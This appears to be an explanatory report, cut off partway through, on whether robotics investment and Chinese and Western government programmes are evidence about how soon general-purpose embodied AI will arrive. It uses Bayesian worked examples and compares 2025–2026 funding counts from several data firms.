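# Robotics investment and government research programmes as evidence about the pace of embodied AI

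## What is embodied AI, and how can money spent on it be evidence of progress?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a humanoid. It takes in camera images, joint positions or the pressure on a gripper and returns movement, whereas a chatbot takes in and returns text. The movement then changes what the system's sensors pick up next. The Chinese researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He base their definition on this loop. They describe an embodied system as one that gathers information, makes decisions and acts by interacting with its environment, and whose intelligent behaviour comes out of that interaction. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the same definition.

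Investors and governments now spend heavily on embodied AI, and people often cite this spending as a sign that capable, general-purpose robots are close. It may be one, and spending is at least easier to measure than technical progress. But investors and governments have many reasons to pay for robots, and only some relate to how soon the robots will work.

### The machines and the models that run them

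Most robots in use today don't meet the definition. *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes the typical factory robot in China as a fixed, single-purpose machine built for precision in jobs like assembly or sorting. Developers of embodied AI want more adaptable robots. Hannas and colleagues give the example of mobile robots on a car assembly line that build a sports car, then an SUV, then a light truck, adjust to changes on the line, and share the data they collect with each other.

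"Physical AI" is the industry's broader label. Hannas and colleagues treat it as a synonym for embodied AI, but funding counts that use it often include self-driving cars, drones and defence systems. A large investment in driverless taxis can therefore raise the total while providing little evidence about robot hands. Chinese usage of "embodied" also covers agents that act only in simulated worlds.

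A humanoid robot has a roughly human upper body, on legs or wheels. The Chinese company UBTech is testing its Walker humanoids in electric-car factories, where they inspect parts, sort materials and do simple assembly, according to MERICS. The label is loose enough that MERICS also applies it to the MIRO U, a six-armed machine that the appliance maker Midea put to work in a washing-machine plant. Humanoids are still a small share of robot production. China made about 12,800 of them in 2025, roughly 90% of the world's total, compared with an annual output of 556,000 industrial robots.

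The recent change is in the software. A foundation model is a neural network that developers train on a very large and varied dataset so that it can handle many tasks. A robot foundation model is one large model that developers train on many robot tasks, often with many robot bodies, and hope to reuse for new ones. One example is GO-1, which the Shanghai company AgiBot announced in 2025 as its first general model.

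A vision-language-action model is a robot foundation model that takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs movements. According to MERICS, the first was Google DeepMind's RT-2. If someone tells the robot to put the apple in the bowl, a language model interprets the image and the sentence together, and the same system then produces the motion of the arm, without an engineer writing a separate program for apples. GO-1 contains a model that links images and language, but MERICS does not class it as a full vision-language-action model. A vision-language-action model isn't necessarily general. The Chinese company Galbot has built three for its G1 robot, one for grasping, one for navigation and one for shops, and MERICS sees their narrow scope as a sign of how hard full autonomy is.

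Teleoperation means that a person steers the robot remotely. The operator may be doing a job at a distance or recording training data. To record data, the operator might fold a shirt through the robot's hands, and the stored images and movements become one example for a model to learn from. Developers need a great many such examples because there is no collection of touch and motion data comparable to the internet's text. This shortage is often called the data gap. Teleoperation also makes demonstrations harder for outsiders to interpret. Company videos show humanoids dancing and kickboxing, but MERICS warns that the robots in them are seldom acting autonomously in real time. Usually, engineers have programmed the routine beforehand or a person is steering, so an investor can't tell from the video alone what the robot can do on its own.

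### Who pays, and for what

A robotics company can receive money in several ways, and we can learn different things from each. In a venture round, a young private company sells new shares to professional investors. The share price implies a value for the whole company, called its valuation. Venture investors usually pay in stages, starting with a "seed" or "Series A" round, and decide at each stage whether to continue. They can get their money back if a larger company buys the start-up or if the start-up lists its shares on a stock exchange. A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), also lets the general public invest, and they usually know less about the company's technology than the early investors did.

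Corporate spending comes out of a firm's own budget. Midea paid to try its robot in its own factory in Wuxi, so it would also find out whether the robot helped. Such spending is fairly informative about whether robots are useful now, although a company may also run a trial for publicity or to learn about a technology it doesn't expect to need for years.

Governments also fund embodied AI through research grants, which pay scientists to work on a problem. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited proposals on topics including how embodied agents should make decisions in complex physical environments. A grant like this is a sign of official interest and a sign that the problem is still open, since governments rarely fund basic research into something that already works.

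State equity funds buy shares in companies, as venture investors do, but they have political as well as financial aims. China's are called guidance funds, and they invest public money and attract private money to sectors the state favours. MERICS reports that a new national guidance fund and three regional funds are to put CNY 1 trillion (about €120 billion) into robotics and other emerging technologies over the next 20 years. A fund with that long to spend its money can be sensible whether useful general-purpose robots arrive in three years or in seventeen.

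In public purchasing, a state body buys the robots itself, as when a city hospital orders delivery robots. Purchase subsidies are similar, and some Chinese provinces and municipalities offer discounts to buyers of humanoids. A buyer who pays full price and then orders more robots has presumably found them worth that price, while a repeat order from a subsidised buyer suggests only that they were worth the discounted price.

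### When spending counts as evidence

People would pay for robots whether a breakthrough is near or far off. Their spending is evidence that one is near only to the extent that they are more likely to spend if it is. If they would pay just as readily either way, even a large payment is no evidence.

Some numbers make this concrete. Let "near" mean that general-purpose robots will be doing paid work in unfamiliar places within, say, five years, and let "far" mean that they won't. Suppose an observer starts out giving "near" a probability of 20%. Suppose too that investors would fund robotics with probability 0.9 if the breakthrough is near and with probability 0.6 if it is far. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability the observer should hold after seeing the funding:

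P(near | funding) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

In a hypothetical set of 100 possible worlds, the breakthrough is near in 20 and far in 80. Investors fund robotics in 18 of the 20 and 48 of the 80. An observer who sees funding could therefore be in any of 66 worlds, and the breakthrough is near in only 18 of them. Seeing the funding raises the probability that the breakthrough is near from 20% to 27%, a small increase for what looked like a strong signal.

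A demanding technical review that robots would pass with probability 0.8 if the breakthrough is near and 0.2 if it is far would be stronger evidence than the funding. Of the 20 "near" worlds, 16 produce a pass, and so do 16 of the 80 "far" worlds, so a pass raises the observer's probability that the breakthrough is near from 20% to 50%. The review is better evidence even though 0.8 is lower than 0.9, because the strength of evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 4 for the review and 1.5 for the funding. In milestone funding, a government releases money in stages and only if the recipient meets set targets. The announcement of such a programme is ordinary funding news, but a later payment is closer to a passed review if the targets are hard and the judges strict.

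On the same figures, if investors refused to fund robotics at all, the observer would be in one of the remaining 34 worlds, and the breakthrough would be near in only two of them, about 6%. On these assumptions, the presence of funding is weak evidence that a breakthrough is near, and its absence would be stronger evidence that one is not, because one would expect to see funding before a breakthrough.

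If five investors decided independently, each with the probabilities above, their combined support would raise the observer's estimate from 20% to about 65%. If four of them copied the first, the five decisions would provide only as much evidence as one, and the estimate would rise only to 27%. Investors do watch each other, and economic theories of herding explain why this can be rational. An observer should therefore treat a long list of backers as weaker evidence than its length suggests.

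All of these probabilities are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. The 0.6 would be too high if venture investors tended to hold back when robots were far from ready. They might, since they see private demonstrations, question the engineers and stand to lose money if they are wrong. But investors are not very good at judging new technology, and don't need to be. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) points out how hard it is to judge unproven teams that sell new technologies into markets that don't exist yet. It recounts how David Cowan, a partner at the venture firm Bessemer, passed up a chance to meet Google's founders in a friend's garage. Bessemer also turned down Intel, Apple and eBay. The paper suggests that investors may be better at sensing how risky a company is than at telling whether it is good. If so, a funding decision is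 weaker evidence about the technology than the diligence behind it would suggest.

### Reasons to pay for something that may be far off

The figure of 0.6 also depends on motive. Plenty of people have good reasons to fund robots that they don't expect to work soon.

Investors may back a company they expect to fail because it has a small chance of a very large payoff. The venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and sold its stake for $4 billion in 2005, 320 times its investment. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, an investment with that payoff breaks even on average if it succeeds one time in 320. An investor could therefore think a robotics company has a 99% chance of failing and still be right to back it. Venture capital as a whole relies on a few large successes to make up for many failures. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite one estimate that about half of venture-backed start-ups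 end up worth nothing to their owners, and another that 10% of investments bring in 85% of the returns.

Staged finance adds a motive that has even less to do with the technology. An early investor in a company that will need several more rounds depends on other investors to fund them. strategy+business' *The Impact of Financing Risk on Innovative Startups*, a summary of an earlier working paper by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, explains that funding a company in stages is risky for early investors but can set off a funding frenzy in a hot market. When everybody expects the next round to happen, it becomes much safer to back a company that needs a lot of money, as hardware companies tend to. An early investment in robotics may therefore depend mostly on whether the investor expects others to keep funding the company two years later, and only indirectly on the robots.

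A related pressure to invest is the fear of missing out, which grows once competitors have invested. A fund loses nothing by skipping a robotics company that fails, but its managers may have to explain for decades why they skipped the next Google.

Companies and states also spend because rivals do. Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has compared robotics to electric cars a decade ago, "a trillion-yuan battlefield waiting to be claimed". If a carmaker believes that whoever builds the supply chain first will dominate the market, it makes sense to start building before the product is ready. Chinese carmakers can also start cheaply, since they already make or buy the batteries, cameras and sensors that robots need. MERICS describes the result as many humanoid companies fighting a price war and burning money in an industry that isn't fully ready for commercial use. UBTech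 keeps spending even though its founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people.

Governments also fund robotics for reasons of security and demography. According to MERICS, Beijing's possible aims include modernising its military, closing gaps in its surveillance network and replacing a shrinking workforce. MERICS also describes an ambition to keep whole industrial supply chains inside the country. A government can foresee an ageing population 20 years ahead, so it could reasonably start work on robots today even if it expected to need all 20 years. A more speculative motive is the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hannas and colleagues argue that many leading Chinese scientists, and increasingly the state, regard embodiment as a route to it. Anyone who holds that view has a reason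 to fund robots that are useless in a factory, provided the research improves understanding of intelligence.

Each of these motives makes funding more likely even if the breakthrough is far off. That brings the two probabilities closer together, so funding is weaker evidence that the breakthrough is near. None of the motives suggests that it is far off, because a government worried about its workforce would spend in either case.

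### Promises, and the money that follows them

Money spent on robots can cause progress as well as indicate it, because it pays for engineers, motors, chips and data. AgiBot has built dedicated facilities where robots generate training data, and large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate data for start-ups. If robots improve because of such facilities, the funding will have come before the progress even if no investor foresaw it.

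It helps to separate the two effects. In the worked example, funding raised the observer's probability from 20% to 27% only because of what it revealed about the world. Suppose the money also turns one in ten of the "far" worlds into "near" ones. The probability then rises to about 35%. Half of the total increase comes from what the investors knew, and the rest from the effect of their money. Someone who only wants a forecast can add the two together, but someone who wants to know how advanced robots are today should count only the first.

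The second effect also depends on whether money can buy what is missing. It can buy more training data or better robot hands. If progress needs a new idea, more money can pay for more people to look for it, which may help a great deal or hardly at all.

Scholars of technology have studied this circularity since at least the 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993) examines three cases on different scales. In a single research project at the chemical company AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. In the rise of membrane technology, a social world formed around the promise of a technology that might exist one day. He uses the third case, the worldwide race to develop high-definition television, to study how Western culture treats the promise of technology in general. His central claim is that people turn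 promises into requirements. When someone says a technology could do something, others make plans on that basis, and eventually working towards it becomes an obligation.

*Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004), a background paper for a research workshop, describes the cycle in more detail. The cycle begins with a diffuse picture of a possible world. People derive more specific functions from that picture, and these define a protected space with a budget and a research project inside it. The results feed into the next round of promises. The gap between the promise and the actual technology may shrink over many rounds, though it doesn't always. The paper also describes a cycle of hype and disappointment, which it associates with information technology and biotechnology. Expectations gather strength, then collapse more or less suddenly and lose their power to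 coordinate people. They may grow back later, sometimes with nearly the same content, and the same field can go through several collapses.

Chinese robotics policy has developed as van Lente would lead one to expect, with a vague hope becoming a set of targets in under two years. In May 2023 the Beijing city government listed embodied intelligence among several "new paths" to explore and called for research and applications. By February 2025, Hannas and colleagues record, the city had a plan with targets of more than 100 key technologies, some 10,000 robots in use and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). Robots improved over the same period, but the targets don't measure how much, because officials could have set them on the strength of the hope alone.

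*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, 2026), a study of how elite American news media write about AI, draws on *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). Research in this tradition treats hype, usually understood as a mistaken prediction, as an action with effects in the present, since people invest in a technology because of the returns they have come to expect. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when it needs continued investment but nobody has yet shown its practical value, as is the case with general-purpose robots.

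Van Lente's few detailed case studies are persuasive about how promises attract resources, but they can't show how often those resources produce what was promised. The theory allows for promises that come true as well as promises that collapse, so it doesn't predict which kind robotics will turn out to be. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, goes a little further and says that early hype in new fields is often far out of proportion to the eventual outcome. That seems fair as a general warning, but it isn't a rate that anyone could put into Bayes' theorem.

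*Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of two areas of nanotechnology (large-area electronics and drug delivery), describes how very open-ended promises can also hold back investment. Such promises work well in policy debates, but companies hesitate to put money into any particular product because nobody has spelled out what customers will want, so each waits for the others to move. If this happens in robotics, a shortage of private money wouldn't show that the technology is far off either, and the 6% in the worked example would be too pessimistic.

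### What investors fund when money is plentiful

The economists Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested part of this argument on a much larger scale. They asked whether easy money during investment booms goes to bad companies, as critics tend to assume, or to risky ones. Both kinds fail often, but a risky company that succeeds should be worth a great deal, while a bad company that survives should still be worth little. Researchers therefore have to look at the successes as well as the failures to tell them apart.

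They took 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2004 and followed them to the end of 2010. They called a quarter "active" if the number of start-ups funded in it was above the median for its period. The two groups of companies turned out quite differently:

| | First funded in active quarters | First funded in quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
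| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Reached a share listing | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing, before new money | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed in the three years after first funding (listed companies) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years (listed companies) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Companies funded in hot markets were more likely to fail and less likely to go public. Those that did go public were worth nearly twice as much on average, and other inventors cited their patents more. The pattern held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf controlled for a company's industry, its age and the year it went public. It also held when they excluded companies funded from 1998 to 2000, at the height of the internet bubble, although the link between hot markets and failure was then less than half as large.

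Inexperienced investors who rush in during booms and make wild bets explain part of the effect. But most of it remained when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's choices in hot markets with the same investor's choices in cold ones. Experienced venture capitalists changed what they funded, and they were the ones who gained from it, since less experienced investors had no measurably bigger successes from hot markets than from cold ones.

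Cause and effect are harder to establish. Exciting, risky technologies may come along at certain times and attract money, in which case a boom would be a real sign of technical opportunity. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked for changes in the supply of venture money that had nothing to do with new technology. They found them by looking at leveraged buyout funds, which buy established companies, often in old industries, largely with borrowed money. Pension funds and university endowments tend to treat buyout funds and venture funds as one category, so when they put more into the category, venture capitalists receive more, whatever the state of technology. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier to isolate this part of the venture supply, the effects became stronger. The extra money itself appears to have led investors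 towards younger, riskier and more inventive companies.

The method assumes that a good period for buyout funds doesn't also predict bolder investors two years later, or riskier inventions, and nobody can fully check this. The sample is also not very representative of robotics. A third of the companies made software or internet products, and only 309 of the 12,285 made industrial goods or materials. Finally, the study tracked what happened to the companies rather than how long their technologies took to mature, which is what a forecaster of robotics would most like to know.

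Still, the worked example needs adjusting for a boom if, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, investors with plenty of money are readier to back ideas that are far from working. If the chance of funding in the "far" worlds rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the same funding news raises the observer's probability that the breakthrough is near from 20% to only 22%. Funding during a boom is therefore poor evidence of how close the breakthrough already is, though the boom may well bring it closer by paying for more unusual attempts, one of which could succeed spectacularly.

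## How much private money is going into robotics, and what does it buy?

Robotics is now in a boom of this kind. The year 2026 is a record by all the main counts, but the counts differ by tens of billions of dollars, largely because their compilers disagree about which companies to include.

### Why the totals disagree

Crunchbase News, part of the data company Crunchbase, counted $47.4 billion of investment in physical AI across 521 deals in the first half of 2026. About a third went to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, which raised $16 billion in February. The count also includes defence firms.

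PitchBook, another data company, puts the total for the same six months at $33.4 billion, according to Head Topics' *ロボット・フィジカルAI企業の資金調達、2026年上半期に334億ドルで2025年通年を上回る*, a Japanese summary of a Business Insider article. That figure can't include Waymo, because Fortune (2026) gives PitchBook's second-quarter total as a record $18.6 billion, which leaves $14.8 billion for the first quarter, less than Waymo's round alone. PitchBook does include defence, and the largest round Head Topics mentions is the $5 billion that the arms maker Anduril raised in May.

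Totals also depend on the region and types of transaction they cover. ION Analytics reports $24.2 billion for physical AI in North America alone in the first quarter of 2026, far more than PitchBook's global total. ION's figure includes acquisitions as well as funding rounds, and Waymo accounts for two-thirds of it.

Crunchbase uses more than one definition. Its narrower count of robotics start-ups had reached $18.8 billion for 2026, against $15 billion for all of 2025, according to vc.ru's *Глобальные инвестиции в стартапы из сферы робототехники*, which reported the total around the middle of the year. The largest recipient in that count was Saronic, which builds uncrewed vessels for defence, whereas Crunchbase's third-quarter figure excludes defence companies. That figure was $9.9 billion, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les levées de fonds dans la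 robotique s’envolent, les usines européennes ralentissent* (2026), a machine-written summary of a trade-magazine article. Adding it to either of the earlier figures would therefore not give a valid nine-month total.

Chinese investment is particularly hard to measure. For the first half of 2026, the Chinese data firm ITJuzi counts 93.5 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion) in 322 deals, while the research firm iiMedia counts 109.2 billion yuan (roughly $16 billion) in 172. iiMedia's average deal is more than twice as large, at 635 million yuan against 290 million. It may leave out small rounds and include some large transactions that ITJuzi classifies differently. Crunchbase puts funding at $13.2 billion for Chinese companies, $12.1 billion for American ones and $1.7 billion for German ones. Le Fil Robotique, which reports these figures, doesn't make clear what period they cover, but the three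 amounts exceed the third-quarter total, so they probably cover nine months. If so, Crunchbase counts less Chinese funding in nine months than either Chinese firm counts in six.

Robotics companies raised $55.8 billion between January and early June 2026, according to the widest count, by the Dutch data company Dealroom. That is nearly double the previous record for a full year, Hannover Messe's *Robotics Is Rolling in Money* (2026) reports. In August the investment firm Prosus Ventures (2026) gave a similar figure, $55 billion, and expected $89 billion by the end of December. F-Prime, an American venture firm that publishes a yearly tally from PitchBook's data, expects only $60.7 billion for the year, of which companies had raised $50.7 billion by the end of September. Faisal (2026), in *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion*, describes F-Prime's total as global,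 but it probably leaves out China. The article's figures for 2022 to 2024 match those in F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), published in March, which covers only the Americas, Europe and Israel. Prosus and F-Prime both invest in young companies, so neither is a neutral source.

Estimates for 2025 still differ, but by less. Javaheri (2026), in PitchBook's report on the year, *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*, counted $27.6 billion in 1,009 deals, and PitchBook has since raised the figure to $28.7 billion. Keay (2026), in *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month*, a newsletter that lists the rounds individually, puts the total at about $35 billion.

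| Who counts | What the count covers | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase, narrow count | Robotics start-ups, some of them in defence | $15 billion | $18.8 billion, to about mid-year |
| F-Prime | Robotics, self-driving and defence, without China | $20.4 billion, later $22.1 billion | $50.7 billion, to end of September |
| PitchBook | Robotics and physical AI worldwide, with defence but without Waymo | $27.6 billion, later $28.7 billion | $33.4 billion, to end of June |
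| Keay | Robotics rounds, month by month | About $35 billion | |
| Crunchbase News, wide count | Physical AI, with Waymo and defence | | $47.4 billion, to end of June |
| Dealroom | Robotics companies of all kinds | | $55.8 billion, to early June |

So even for 2025 alone, both $15 billion and a figure more than twice as large are defensible. Year-on-year growth is more reliable than any of these totals, provided both years come from the same count. Some of the money also isn't strictly private. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, was one of the backers when the robot developer Genesis AI raised $500 million in November 2026, and state-backed funds invest in many Chinese companies.

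### How much of it is for general-purpose robots

Most of the money in these totals has little to do with a robot that could learn any household or factory job. PitchBook's figure for 2025 includes $6.2 billion for drones and other uncrewed aircraft and $1.1 billion for surgical robots. It also includes investment in Hadrian, which runs automated factories for aerospace and defence parts.

F-Prime's total for 2025 is the easiest to take apart, because the firm sorts companies by what they build and shows the largest rounds. The subtraction goes like this:

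| Step | Amount removed | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| All robotics funding in 2025 | | $20.4 billion |
| Remove self-driving vehicles | $0.9 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Remove defence and security | $6.3 billion | $13.2 billion |
| Remove other robots built for one industry, such as warehouse and surgical robots | $5.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Remove sensors, components and other supporting technology | $1.5 billion | $6.1 billion |
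| Remove the 13 rounds of $100 million or more | $5.8 billion | About $0.3 billion |

General-purpose robots, which F-Prime defines as humanoids and robot foundation models that draw on generative AI, received $6.1 billion, or 30% of the total. That is the correct figure for the field because the large rounds in the last step did fund general-purpose robots. The step is useful because it shows how few companies received the money. Two rounds, of $1.5 billion and $1 billion, made up two-fifths of the $6.1 billion, while all the companies that raised less than $100 million received about $300 million combined.

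A headline total can also make the change look too small. F-Prime's total grew by less than 3% between 2024 and 2025, from $19.9 billion to $20.4 billion. Over the same period, funding for general-purpose robots tripled from $2 billion, and funding for defence robots nearly doubled. Self-driving companies raised $8.4 billion in 2024 but only $0.9 billion in 2025, while they spent the money they already had. This drop offset almost all the growth elsewhere. In 2021, half of all robotics funding went to self-driving vehicles and only about $100 million went to general-purpose robots.

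In 2026, by contrast, large self-driving and defence rounds exaggerate the growth. Waymo raised $16 billion for self-driving, and the British company Wayve raised $1.2 billion in February. In defence, Anduril raised $5 billion, Saronic $1.75 billion and the drone developer Shield AI $1.5 billion. If F-Prime counts all five rounds, as its categories suggest, they make up half of the $50.7 billion it recorded by the end of September. The remaining $25 billion or so would still exceed the previous year's entire total, so there is a boom even without them. But F-Prime's 2025 total without self-driving and defence was $13.2 billion, so investment outside those two fields has slightly less than doubled. Even that overstates the growth, because the $25 billion still includes smaller self-driving and defence rounds.

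Dealroom counts $8.7 billion of investment in humanoids alone between January and 22 July 2026. That is more than the $6.1 billion F-Prime counts for humanoids and robot foundation models together in all of 2025. F-Prime excludes Chinese companies, which may explain part of the difference.

### More money, not many more deals

In 2025 the number of robotics deals hardly moved from quarter to quarter, while the money in them swung widely. These are Javaheri's figures, with the average deal worked out from them:

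| Quarter of 2025 | Deals | Money raised | Average deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 252 | $4.0 billion | $16 million |
| Second | 263 | $11.9 billion | $45 million |
| Third | 245 | $5.9 billion | $24 million |
| Fourth | 249 | $5.8 billion | $23 million |

Funding tripled between the first and second quarters, but investors made only 11 more deals. Javaheri attributes the jump to several large financings of mature companies. The deal counts suggest that about as many investors were willing to invest throughout, and that these large financings happened to fall in the same quarter. The rise in funding in the spring and the drop by the autumn are therefore weak evidence that investors became more or less optimistic about robots.

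Waymo's funding round affects the February 2026 figures even more. Keay lists 113 other robotics rounds that month, worth $4.4 billion in total. Including Waymo's round would raise the total to $20.4 billion, and Waymo would account for 78% of it.

Over longer periods, the number of deals has grown, but much more slowly than the money invested. Investors made 907 robotics deals in 2021, at the height of the previous venture boom, and 1,009 in 2025, an increase of 11%. The money invested more than doubled, from $13.3 billion to $27.7 billion. F-Prime finds that rounds of more than $50 million account for all the growth since 2023. In 2025, 29 rounds of more than $150 million each supplied two-thirds of the money in its sample. Rounds of $2.5 million to $15 million, the kind that very young companies raise, brought in $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion each year from 2022 to 2025, slightly less than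 the $1.4 billion of 2021.

This concentration extends beyond robotics. Axios (2026) reports that deals of $100 million or more made up over 81% of all venture money invested in American companies in the first half of 2026. Abundant capital across the market, as in the hot markets that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied, would produce the same pattern in robotics even if investors had learned nothing new about robots.

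It also limits what we can learn about the technology from the totals. Five investors who decide independently provide much more evidence than one, but the big totals mostly reflect a small number of decisions. The investors behind those decisions also overlap. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, led a $1.4 billion round for Skild AI, which develops software to control many kinds of robot, and Nvidia's venture arm joined it. Nvidia also invested in Walden Robotics, a new American maker of general-purpose robots. Nvidia sells the chips that robot developers train their models on, so it can gain from a robotics boom even if most of the robots disappoint.

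However, an investor about to put in hundreds of millions of dollars has more reason to test the robots than one putting in $5 million, so a large round may be better evidence than a small one. Adding up the dollars gives a $500 million round a hundred times the weight of a $5 million round, but it is unlikely to be a hundred times better as evidence.

### Bodies, models, parts and data

Robotics companies spend their money on different things. Those that build humanoids need motors, hands, batteries and an assembly line, while those that develop robot foundation models mostly need researchers, computing power and recordings of robots at work, and may run their models on other firms' machines.

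Among the makers of robot bodies, Apptronik, an American humanoid company, raised $520 million in February 2026 from backers including Google and Mercedes-Benz. Germany's Neura Robotics announced a round in June that vc.ru puts at $1.4 billion, though Le Fil Robotique says only that it could reach that sum. Agile Robots, a Munich company that makes industrial arms, mobile robots and humanoids, raised $500 million in November. Unitree raised about $900 million in August by listing its shares in Shanghai, so that money doesn't belong in a count of venture rounds.

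Developers of robot foundation models now raise comparable amounts, often at a much earlier stage. Physical Intelligence raised $600 million in November 2025 and about $1 billion more in May 2026. Skild AI raised $1.4 billion in January 2026, and Generalist AI raised $400 million in June. Rhoda AI came out of secrecy early in the year with $450 million from its first large round. Together these four companies raised about $3.25 billion in the first half of 2026. In all of 2025, PitchBook counted 59 deals worth $2.5 billion for AI autonomy platforms, its nearest category.

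Spending on models is hard to separate from spending on robot bodies. Genesis AI will spend its $500 million on making its own robot, Eno, more dexterous and on first deployments with customers. PitchBook has no humanoid category and lists Galbot, a Chinese company with its own humanoid and three models of its own, under assembly and manufacturing robots.

Parts makers receive much less. Robot hardware and components drew $1.5 billion in 2025 across 134 deals, while robot software and AI drew $3.4 billion across 124. The average deal was about $11 million for parts and $27 million for software. Physical Intelligence alone received 71% of the software money in the fourth quarter, so even this gap depends heavily on a few companies.

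Spending on training data is harder to measure, because none of PitchBook's eight segments covers it specifically and robot developers pay for much of it from their own funding rounds. But investors have noticed the suppliers. Prosus Ventures lists data-infrastructure start-ups as a separate group in its map of the industry, alongside model laboratories and humanoid makers. PitchBook's *Robotics & Physical AI* page announces an October 2026 research note on whether suppliers of robot learning data and tools can build lasting businesses.

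By contrast, two large American rounds in the autumn went to companies that automate specific jobs. Bedrock Robotics, which automates construction machines, raised $600 million in October, and Path Robotics, which makes welding robots, raised $300 million in November. Le Fil Robotique concludes that the biggest American rounds are paying for narrow jobs in which a customer can measure the return in earth moved or parts welded. That fits Bedrock and Path, but Skild AI and Physical Intelligence both raised more in 2026 for software that is meant to be general. Funding for warehouse and logistics robots fell by 28.5% in 2025, to $1.2 billion, even though mobile robots already work in warehouses.

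### What established companies spend

Venture totals mostly leave out what established companies spend on robots. SoftBank's largest robotics commitment is its October 2025 agreement to buy ABB Robotics, the robot division of the Swiss-Swedish engineering group ABB, in a deal that values the business at $5.375 billion. The money would go to ABB for an existing business, so it wouldn't directly fund new research. In early November 2026 the Chinese authorities barred SoftBank from taking over the division's operations in China, and talks were continuing later that month. SoftBank has also joined ASI in a $225 million effort to automate heavy construction equipment, according to The Robot Report. With its stake in Skild AI, SoftBank is investing in factory robots, construction machines and a general model at once, which makes sense for a company that believes in robotics but doesn't know which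 part will be profitable.

Samsung's part in these rounds is smaller. Klionsky's *Top Early-Stage Robotics Raises (2026)* lists Samsung's venture arm among more than a dozen investors in Walden Robotics, which raised $300 million in its first round. Toyota co-led the round, and Boeing and the venture arm of the warehouse owner Prologis also took part. Companies like these could become Walden's customers, and a small stake gives them an early look at its robots, which can be worthwhile even if they don't expect a breakthrough soon.

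A production line is a firmer commitment. F-Prime reports that Tesla is converting lines at its Fremont factory in California to make its Optimus humanoid and aims to build a million a year. Hyundai is due to receive the new Atlas humanoid from Boston Dynamics. Tesla doesn't fund Optimus through venture rounds, so a count of start-up funding misses one of the largest humanoid projects in the world. Such counts can also miss acquisitions. PitchBook reports that in October 2026 the chipmaker AMD struck an $8.2 billion deal for World Labs, which develops world models, AI systems that represent a physical scene and predict how it will change. The deal is worth nearly as much as all the funding Dealroom counts for humanoid companies from January to late July.

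### Next to the language-model companies

This investment is still small beside the money going into chatbots. SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026), drawing on Crunchbase data, reports that start-ups worldwide raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026 and that OpenAI and Anthropic took $217 billion of it, or 43%. Crunchbase's widest figure for physical AI, $47.4 billion, is about 9% of the same total, and 6% without Waymo. *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026) puts Anthropic's second-quarter round at $65 billion, almost twice the total PitchBook counted for robotics and physical AI in six months.

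The gap is wider still for the robotics companies that most resemble OpenAI and Anthropic. Physical Intelligence, Skild AI, Generalist AI and Rhoda AI together raised about one sixty-seventh as much as those two did in the same half-year. Investors' greater confidence in chatbots doesn't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic also need enormous amounts of computing power to serve their existing customers. Robot-model developers have few customers and so far are mostly paying for research.

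The investment firm Activant Capital argues that the case for the most expensive robotics start-ups depends on whether robot intelligence can improve steadily with more data and computing power, as language models did. Investors who think it can improve this way have good reason to favour models and data over motors. On that view, many robot bodies are good enough to learn with, and the bottleneck is the robots' skills. AMD's purchase is consistent with this view, since a good world model could let robots practise in simulation when real recordings are scarce.

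But investors also choose the part of an industry where they expect profits. Javaheri attributes the large software rounds to the hope that platforms that coordinate many robots will capture much of the long-term value. A developer can sell one model for many bodies, whereas humanoid makers in China are already in a price war. An investor could therefore believe that robot hands are the hardest remaining problem and still prefer to own the software. Model developers also need large sums for computing power before they have anything to sell, so their rounds are large whether or not they are working on the bottleneck.

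The large sums for Neura, Apptronik and Genesis AI's work on dexterity suggest that investors don't think robot hardware is finished either. Their spending is therefore only moderate evidence that robots lack models and data more than anything else, but it is better evidence that robots don't yet have general ability. If investors thought a capable model already existed, they would probably fund factories and fleets of robots to use it, but much of the money for general-purpose robots still goes to companies trying to train such a model.

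## What do company valuations imply about when useful robots will arrive?

Funding totals show how much money investors put in. A robotics company's valuation also depends on when they expect to get it back, because a robot that starts earning money in three years is worth more today than the same robot would be if it started in fifteen. But we can't work out the date investors have in mind from the valuation alone, because the same valuation fits many dates.

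### One price, many dates

A simple formula gives the price that an investor should be willing to pay:

V = pX / (1 + r)^T

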